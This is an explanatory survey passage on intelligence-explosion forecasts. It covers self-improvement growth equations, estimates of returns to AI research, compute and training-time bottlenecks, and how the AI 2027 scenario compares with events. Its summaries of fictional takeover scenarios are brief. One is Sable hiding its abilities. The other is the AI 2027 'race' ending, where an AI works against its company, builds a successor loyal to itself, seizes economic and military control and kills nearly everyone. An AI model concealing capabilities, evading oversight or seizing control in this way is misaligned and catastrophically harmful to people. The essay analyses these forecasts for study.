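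The video channel AI in Context retold the story with an AI closer to existing ones. According to its account of the differences between the Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own version, today's most powerful models don't reason in lists of numbers or think as one mind across hundreds of thousands of chips. The AI in the video reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and trains itself directly. The channel's makers think such a system might still be dangerous without any major breakthrough in design. That may be true, but removing the shared mind also removes the main reason for Sable's sudden overnight improvement.

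One critic objected to that jump with an argument like Christiano's. Galvanic would probably have found a poor version of the new technique first and tested it on fewer chips before trying 200,000. The run uses 3.2 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $6 million to $13 million at $2 to $4 an hour. An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis for that price would be useful for many other things, and slightly weaker systems should already have changed the world. In the book they hardly have, and no other AI does anything important. The critic accepted that this may simply have made the story easier to write, and didn't think smoother progress would necessarily be safe.

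Real AI systems have become good at mathematics publicly and in stages, moving from Olympiad problems to open research problems. That looks more like Christiano's gradual progress than like one secret night at Galvanic. Yudkowsky could reply that AI systems may be capable of more than their public results show. That is possible, but each public success shrinks the gap between what people know AI can do and the abilities Sable had to hide.

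On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* They hope so, but say that extra time would matter only if people used it to change course. They think better computer security and stricter laboratory controls would help a little, but that a superintelligence would find another way to act. They conclude that the realistic time to stop one is before anyone builds it, even if it would have developed slowly.

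## The mathematics of a self-improvement loop

Tegmark could simply decide that Prometheus needed about an hour for each redesign. Researchers who model a self-improvement loop have to derive its pace from assumptions about how research works. Many recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

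Here *A* is the level of technology, *dA/dt* is how fast it improves, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances, which is Thorstad's point about the fishing pond. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth once technology is four times as advanced. Growth therefore keeps slowing unless the number of researchers rises, and Jones suggested that a growing population had kept growth steady.

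### Closing the loop

AI could supply the extra researchers. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how many AI researchers a given amount of hardware can run. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers is the stock of compute, *C*, multiplied by *A*. Ord puts *C × A* in place of *L*, which adds a factor of *A^λ* to the equation. With hardware fixed, everything except *A* becomes a single constant, *k*:

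*dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β*

If λ is larger than β, *p* is above 1 and the loop speeds up. If λ is smaller, *p* is below 1 and the loop slows down, though *A* still grows.

Most estimates concern a different number, the returns to software research, *r*, which equals λ/β. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates when *r* is above 1, which is also when *p* is above 1. Away from that threshold the two can differ a great deal, and *p* measures how sharply the loop accelerates. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and *p* is 1.1. If λ is 0.06 and β is 0.05, *r* is still 1.2 but *p* is only 1.01, so the loop speeds up far more gently.

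Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year. Three values of *p* that look similar lead to very different results:

| End of year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

When *p* is 1, *A* doubles about every eight months for ever. When *p* is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Mathematicians call the end of those five years a singularity, though *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that growth of this kind typically bends into an S-shaped curve long before reaching it. An explosion would be hard to see coming. The first row of the table shows that after a year, the loop that will explode is only about a quarter ahead of the one that will slow down, and AI researchers can't measure software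 progress precisely enough to be sure of a difference that small.

The equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, worries instead that the equation may exaggerate what many mediocre AIs could do. If numbers could always replace ability, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible.

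### Solomonoff's loop

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published a simple version of the loop, the "speed explosion" described earlier. Doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. This corresponds to *p* = 2, which assumes that researchers never duplicate effort (λ = 1) and ideas never get harder to find (β = 0). Both assumptions are far too optimistic, because each doubling in chip development has needed more labour and money than the last.

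Ord's objection would apply even if both assumptions were true. The equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain instantly helped to produce the next. But an AI company gets little benefit from a better training method until it has used that method to train a model. Improvement therefore comes in steps, and each step takes one generation time.

If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and ability stays finite however large the gains are. Suppose Solomonoff's researchers can't complete a doubling in less than three months. The first four doublings still take two years, one year, six months and three months, but the fifth also takes three months. By the end of year 4, computers have doubled in speed five times, so they are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on, speed grows exponentially,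 doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year.

Ord proves that a loop made of separate steps reaches a singularity only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and ability grows without limit over those generations. Generation times can approach zero without shrinking fast enough. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the loop completes 82 generations in five years but never completes infinitely many in a finite time. If the times do shrink fast enough, the loop can reach a singularity even when each generation adds less ability than the last.

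If every generation takes the same amount of time, even enormous gains can't produce a singularity, where ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose ability starts at 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level, giving 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each generation takes a year, ability rises about three-million-fold in five years but stays finite, whereas the continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after one year. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improvement, likewise separates the size of a gain from its timing, since a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

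Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. An AI can already rewrite its scaffolding (the software that connects a model to tools and other models) within seconds, but a fixed model that only redesigns its scaffolding would probably run out of improvements soon. Better ways to train a model from scratch take months to have an effect, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

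### The phases of an explosion

If generation time has a minimum and ability has a ceiling, an explosion could go through four phases:

1. People do nearly all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall. The growth rate itself rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Ability still grows exponentially, but at a much faster machine pace.
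4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Ord's third phase assumes that each generation improves ability by a constant percentage. If the percentage falls, growth may slow before ability gets near any ceiling. Hardware, a lack of training data or the limits of neural networks could set that ceiling, so an explosion might end well short of the greatest possible intelligence.

During the second phase, the figures would seem to point to a singularity, and a forecaster who extended the curve would get the date badly wrong. But the danger depends mostly on the speed and length of the third phase. If recursive self-improvement only made AI research ten times faster, the shape of the curve wouldn't change, but Ord thinks the pace could still be dangerously fast for safety research and for society.

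### Why local measurements can't settle it

Ord also warns that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period. Suppose a measure of ability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on. Its growth is faster than exponential but finite at every date, though the first few months look like the start of a singularity. A loop with weak returns now could also explode later if its returns improved. The estimates below avoid this problem only by assuming that Jones's equation keeps its form outside the tested range.

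He accepts that returns above the threshold are some evidence for an explosion and that returns below it are some evidence against one. He would also watch whether returns are rising and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times. This seems practical, since a company knows how long its training runs take, whereas there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

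The choice of unit causes less trouble here than it did for Good's argument. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, so switching to a logarithmic scale can change whether growth is exponential but not whether there is a singularity. But some popular measures could go to infinity for an uninteresting reason. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, publishes a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. An AI that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

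### How Eth and Davidson estimated r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain returns to research with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the next takes only three papers and the requirement keeps rising by half, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last. The returns to research, *r*, are about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

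Nobody has yet observed a fully automated loop, so they estimated *r* from human research. If software efficiency grows by 28 per cent a year while the research workforce grows by 7 per cent, *r* is roughly 28 divided by 7, or 4. Those are their rough figures for algorithms in general. For the other fields they used estimates by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
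| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Eth and Davidson considered image recognition the most relevant of the fields Epoch studied, but its plausible range ran from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best data didn't clearly show that *r* was above 1. The figure also has two weaknesses. Epoch counted researchers without accounting for changes in how good they are, and it measured the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one.

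They then raised the estimates to account for gains that these figures miss. Fine-tuning and scaffolding add to the benefits of better training. Software research also produces new abilities, and they count a new ability as a "doubling" if it is as useful as running twice as many copies. They thought each of these two kinds of gain might double *r*, so their best guess was about 1 to 4. But all the data came from years when hardware was growing quickly, so for a loop with fixed hardware they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, which allows for either a fizzle or an explosion.

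A fizzle could still be fast. Suppose software first doubles in a month, *r* is 0.7 and no effort is duplicated. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. If *r* is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the equation predicts infinitely good software in less than three months.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

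Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned this into a forecast in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They began with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which gives 900 times as much research labour. In their economic model, this makes software progress only about 15 times as fast, because the compute for experiments stays the same and the 30 copies duplicate some of one another's work. They also used surveys of AI researchers and settled on a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

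Their median for *r* was 1.2, which they reached by adjusting the image-recognition figure five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar methods help too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy gains that come with each larger scale of hardware | 1.7 |
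| Researchers use up more of the easy ideas before full automation | 1.2 |

The estimate of *r* is close enough to 1 that a modest change to one step removes the acceleration. For the first adjustment, they multiplied by 2, a figure between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and left the other steps alone, *r* would have been almost exactly 1. Because the estimate is so uncertain, they vary *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations.

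They also had to guess how much software could improve. They roughly assumed that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. Better data and learning methods might then make training far more efficient than the brain. They allowed for between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements in total, and made *r* fall steadily to zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, *r* drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, so progress in a typical run speeds up at first and then slows down.

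Their simulations gave about a 60 per cent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. The chance of at least three years' progress within four months was about 40 per cent. Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. These figures count total AI progress at the recent pace. They attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone would have to make six years' worth of its usual progress to match three years of total progress.

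Three years of progress in a few months would be an intelligence explosion by GovAI's definition, but it would be much slower than the take-offs of hours or days that Vinge and Yudkowsky described. Davidson and Houlden call their own view intermediate. In another version of their model, AI speeds up research gradually before it can do all of it, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32 per cent. This is partly because Davidson and Houlden started this version earlier, with a higher *r* and more room for improvement.

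Davidson and Houlden assumed that compute stays constant, which probably makes their forecast too slow. They also assumed that nobody pauses to understand new systems or check that they are safe, so it is a forecast of what the technology would allow rather than what companies would choose to do. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact percentages.

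### Would scarce compute stop the loop?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a company suddenly has 900 times as much research labour and no more chips, most of its AI researchers may spend their time waiting to run tests. This is Thorstad's bottleneck argument applied to software, and it is the most serious objection to these forecasts.

The effect of extra labour depends on how well thought can substitute for experiments. Davidson and Houlden used a formula in which research effort is roughly the square root of the product of labour and compute. If labour rises 900-fold and compute stays fixed, effort rises 30-fold before any discount for duplication, and more labour can raise it without limit. But suppose each unit of research needs some labour and some compute, and at the start each accounts for half the cost. Effort is then the harmonic mean, *2 ÷ (1/L + 1/C)*, with labour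 and compute both starting at 1. A 900-fold rise in labour now almost doubles effort, and no amount of labour can more than double it.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think AI could work around the shortage of compute. As software becomes more efficient, an experiment of a given size needs less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also sometimes replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI could also catch mistakes before a test starts, stop the test once the result is clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as prompting.

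Some of these replies are weaker than they look. Davidson and Houlden note that the most important experiments are about as large as the training run for a leading model. Such experiments get bigger as the models do, so growth in compute hasn't made more of them possible. Small experiments are also a poor guide to ideas that work only at a large scale. According to Tadepalli, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for about a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attributed all but a factor of 2.6 to changes whose benefits depend on scale. If that pattern held and companies stopped adding compute, better algorithms would bring far smaller gains than they have in the past.

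Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer another explanation. Companies knew they would soon have more compute, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. An AI working with fixed hardware would look for different kinds of improvements. We can't tell from history how many it would find, because nobody has had much reason to search for them.

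### Would training time stop it?

A company may need months to train a leading model from scratch, which sets a minimum generation time unless training gets faster. Eth and Davidson answer that companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could finish the next run in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion, not prevent it.

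Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. On their rough median assumptions, an accelerating loop would then need six software doublings, instead of five, to double its pace. The forecasts barely changed. But this version assumes that training can keep getting shorter, which Ord doubts.

Even a fixed generation time might not rule out the milder forecast of three years of progress in one. Effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold gain. If each generation takes three months, four fit into a year, and each must be about 5.6 times as good as the last. Ten years of progress in one would require each to be more than 300 times as good, so a three-month minimum makes that extreme forecast much harder to believe.

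### Newer estimates

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much one generation's gain in ability adds to the next, so they don't have to assume that AI does all the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On their rough figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, moving from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

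To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Early studies found no clear benefit from AI for engineers, while Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. They consider the staff's estimate too high, so they conclude that the loop was probably not yet strong enough. However, the gain per point may have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would have been 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. They say the effect is probably increasing.

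A loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. If AI speeds up only some parts of AI development, the others eventually limit overall progress. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", and think AI progress might accelerate on tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, before it accelerates more broadly.

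Tadepalli addresses his own objection about the first-year students by requiring two kinds of progress. AI has to become able to do more of the tasks in AI research, or the work left to humans will slow the whole process. It also has to need less computing power to run, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread too thinly over the new tasks. His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. Both were above 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion.

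The 1.07 comes from comparing software efficiency, which grows about 2.5-fold a year, with research staff, which grows about 2.4-fold. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains run from about 1.1-fold, which counts only improvements that work at every scale, to 3.2-fold, and across that range the returns would run from about 0.1 to about 1.4. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. His model also leaves out compute for experiments, so his result doesn't answer the most serious objection.

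### Experiments that could help

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had earlier tried to measure how well labour can replace compute by studying how AI companies responded to changes in price. The joint paper calls those findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. Since this would be expensive, companies could vary AI labour instead of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

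The manager survey may not be precise enough to distinguish the two formulas. Doubling labour alone raises research effort by 41 per cent under Davidson and Houlden's formula and by 33 per cent under the harmonic mean, a difference few managers could detect. The difference would be hard to miss with 100 times the labour, when research effort rises tenfold under the first formula and slightly less than doubles under the second. A company could not hire 100 times as many researchers for a test, but it could give one team 100 times as much AI labour as another and the same compute for experiments.

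## The AI 2027 scenario compared with events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for a take-off, whereas Davidson and Houlden gave probabilities for different speeds but no dates. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. The team published the forecasts behind the story, so readers can check it against events, which they can't do with the stories about Clippy and Sable.

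The team wrote one period at a time, asking what would plausibly come next, and sometimes scrapped a draft and started again. They also ran wargames in which participants played companies and governments. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, even if a particular detail was unlikely. The dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since added a note saying that 2027 had been the single most likely year, but that their medians were later.

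The story splits in October 2027, when OpenBrain finds evidence that its best AI is working against it. In the "race" ending, a committee of company leaders and officials carries on because a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself, gains control of the economy and the military, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts that AI down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives, some months later, and a small group of people controls it.

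### How years of research become months

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the take-off into four milestones. A superhuman coder does programming tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer, and the company can afford to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher has the same advantage in speed and number of copies across the whole research job, including choosing experiments. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar advantage in every kind of intellectual work.

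Each milestone has a multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, one week of research produces as much software progress as five weeks without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help or extra hardware:

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next | Simulated time to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
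| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | | |

The multiplier rises during each stage. If it climbs exponentially from *a* to *b* as the researchers cross a gap of *H* human years, the stage takes:

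*time = (H ÷ a) × (1 − a/b) ÷ ln(b/a)*

For the second stage, the calculation is (19 ÷ 25) × 0.9 ÷ 2.3, or 0.3 years. The third stage comes to 0.16 years. The first comes to 0.4 years, but Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, which lowers the median to 0.3 years. Altogether, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months.

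The story's dates are much more precise than the forecast's. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the forecast's median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the race ending, and the 80 per cent range runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### Where the numbers come from

The multiplier of 5 is based on guesses. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the gains from giving all the chips to one project at a time, running smaller experiments, wasting fewer of them and making each more informative, then reduced the estimate to account for blind spots shared by all copies of the coder. The result was 5.8, which they lowered to 5 and called "just a guess".

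The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. They thought this was too high and used two other methods, which gave 26 and 24. For the 26, they started with a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60 per cent of their usual speed with a tenth of the compute. They guessed that the figure at leading companies would be 40 per cent. On that basis, researchers who thought 30 times as fast but had no extra chips would make progress seven times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 for the extra workers and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best, then roughly halved it because copies think alike. For the 24, they adjusted answers from five current or former employees of AI companies.

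They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, but both include the same factor of 2.5, which they derived from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 250 also depends on this survey. The median answer was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the judgement about experiments of its best researcher rather than its median one. Two such steps multiply the speed of progress by about 10, if the pattern continues beyond the best human. The last step, from 250 to 2,000, is a rough estimate. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there isn't enough evidence to do without it.

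The human-only times are just as uncertain. To get 19 years, they assumed the field would have done 10 years' worth of research by the time AI matched a median researcher, and would need 5 more years to reach a superhuman researcher. Going from 10 to 15 is 0.58 of a doubling. The next gap is twice as wide, so it takes 1.17 doublings, from 15 to about 34, or 19 more years. If the 5 years were 10, the same method would give 60 years, and the stage would last 11 months instead of less than 4. Three professional forecasters they consulted gave a median of one year for this stage.

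Their figures imply returns to software research of about 4, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland think estimates like Davidson's give too little weight to new abilities, which older methods might never have reached with any amount of compute.

### The entries for 2025

The AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

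| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Coding agents developed much as the scenario described. Its mid-2025 entry describes agents that make large changes to programs on their own and sometimes save days of work, but are expensive and unreliable. Demand then grew very quickly. Claude Code's annualized revenue was over $500 million in September 2025, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put it at over $2.5 billion the following April.

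Compute also grew roughly as predicted, except possibly in the size of the largest training run. The AI Futures Project's best guess was that no company had carried out a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Companies were buying the expected amount of hardware but apparently not using it to train a single very large model.

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, so the team averaged by category. A simple average would have been 75 per cent. A post on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the total mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while on AI's speed-up of research the team had scored actual progress at only 17 per cent of the prediction. The objection is serious because that speed-up drives the whole take-off. The score was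 low mainly because the team decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. A reply on the same page pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the forecast.

By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had raised the overall figure in the grading post to about 75 per cent. While AI 2027 had overestimated the pace of progress, most other forecasters had underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little. Those who had expected too much were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly off.

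### The state's role

Governments have followed the scenario less closely. In its version of 2026, China merges its AI research into a single national effort led by DeepCent and builds it a vast data centre beside a nuclear power station. There is no public sign of such a merger, and DeepSeek and other Chinese companies still compete with one another. In the scenario, the US Defense Department quietly begins contracting directly with OpenBrain in late 2026. The real department had publicly announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI by July 2025. The scenario's most important government actions, including China's theft of an OpenBrain model, come in 2027.

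### The dispute over the timeline model

The take-off forecast assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* supported that date with a separate model that extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. One version used a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

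The blogger titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start, and that the team had given little reason for choosing it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months. An AI that begins with 15-minute tasks reaches tasks that take a working month after about 28 months. One that begins with one-second tasks, which are 900 times shorter, gets there only 11 months later, compared with 44 months later under ordinary exponential growth.

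Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after earlier feedback, which moved his dates back "noticeably but not greatly". He had also added an analysis of how much the superexponential assumption mattered. The team admitted that a graph it had shared contained an error. Measured time horizons had grown at 66 per cent of the pace on that graph, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the actual model.

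In December 2025 the team replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before then. The new model still relied on time horizons, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that this had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, and people still disagree strongly about the superexponential curve. The three now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, so the team now largely agrees with titotal about the method.

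### Dates that moved out and back

| When | The team's forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for the same milestone is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

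The April change happened partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80 per cent reliability, but the model led him to lower this to one-year tasks.

The last change followed a report by METR on research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used its figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put events five months ahead of the scenario. In the scenario, AI speeds up research 1.9-fold by the end of 2026, but that figure applies only to software. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of all progress to growing compute. If AI speeds up only the software half, an overall figure of 1.7 means software is advancing about 2.4 times as fast as it would without AI.

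Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model was wrong but couldn't determine why. Their simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Outsiders can't fully check the evidence for this revision, because Anthropic removed most of what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found most informative.

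### Naam's comparison

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the scenario is far ahead of reality. In his September essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) compared the scenario's time horizons with measurements of real research work and concluded that the two look nothing alike. He also estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

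In November he published updated figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). At 80 per cent reliability, the time horizons in the scenario were 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 114 times as long as Google's. He found that the gap had widened between June and October. His numbers imply that OpenAI's internal horizon was about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

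A large part of the gap comes from the kind of task. METR's tests need tasks a computer can mark, while real research requests are often vague. Some may even be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15 per cent of requests were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, which would make its measured horizon much shorter. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that AI's horizon at 50 per cent reliability was about 20 times longer on large software jobs with easily checked results than on METR's tests.

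The scenario looks too fast even on METR's scale. Naam's reconstruction gives the best models an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. If that doubles every four months, it will be about 53 hours at the end of the year. In a central run of the team's original forecasting model, the horizon reached 120 hours, or three working weeks, by then.

Naam and the AI 2027 team also looked at different companies. He used data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had not published comparable figures, while the team's latest revision relies mainly on Anthropic. Both could be right if Anthropic is well ahead. But Naam's figures measure how reliably AI completes a task alone, and researchers can work much faster with an assistant that often fails, as long as they can spot its failures easily. His comparison is therefore good evidence against the scenario's picture of independent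 AI workers, but weaker evidence about the speed of research.

### The untested take-off

So far, events can be compared only with the part of the scenario before the take-off. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was running at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and calculated that if the whole scenario slowed in proportion, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the later figure of 75 per cent of the predicted pace, and without that allowance, the take-off would run from about August 2027 to autumn 2028.

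This calculation lengthens the take-off but doesn't test the speed-ups that make it fast. Estimates so far put the speed-up at around 2, while the take-off needs 5, 25, 250 and finally 2,000. If the four multipliers were instead 5, 10, 25 and 50, and the human-only times stayed the same, the three stages would last about 7 months, 15 months and nearly 3 years. Going from superhuman coder to superintelligence would then take about four and a half years instead of ten months. The record up to November 2026 is compatible with either outcome.

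## How far AI had sped up AI research by late 2026

AI 2027's take-off depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the most direct evidence comes from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a way to show the public and governments how fast the work is going. The company plans to publish it regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

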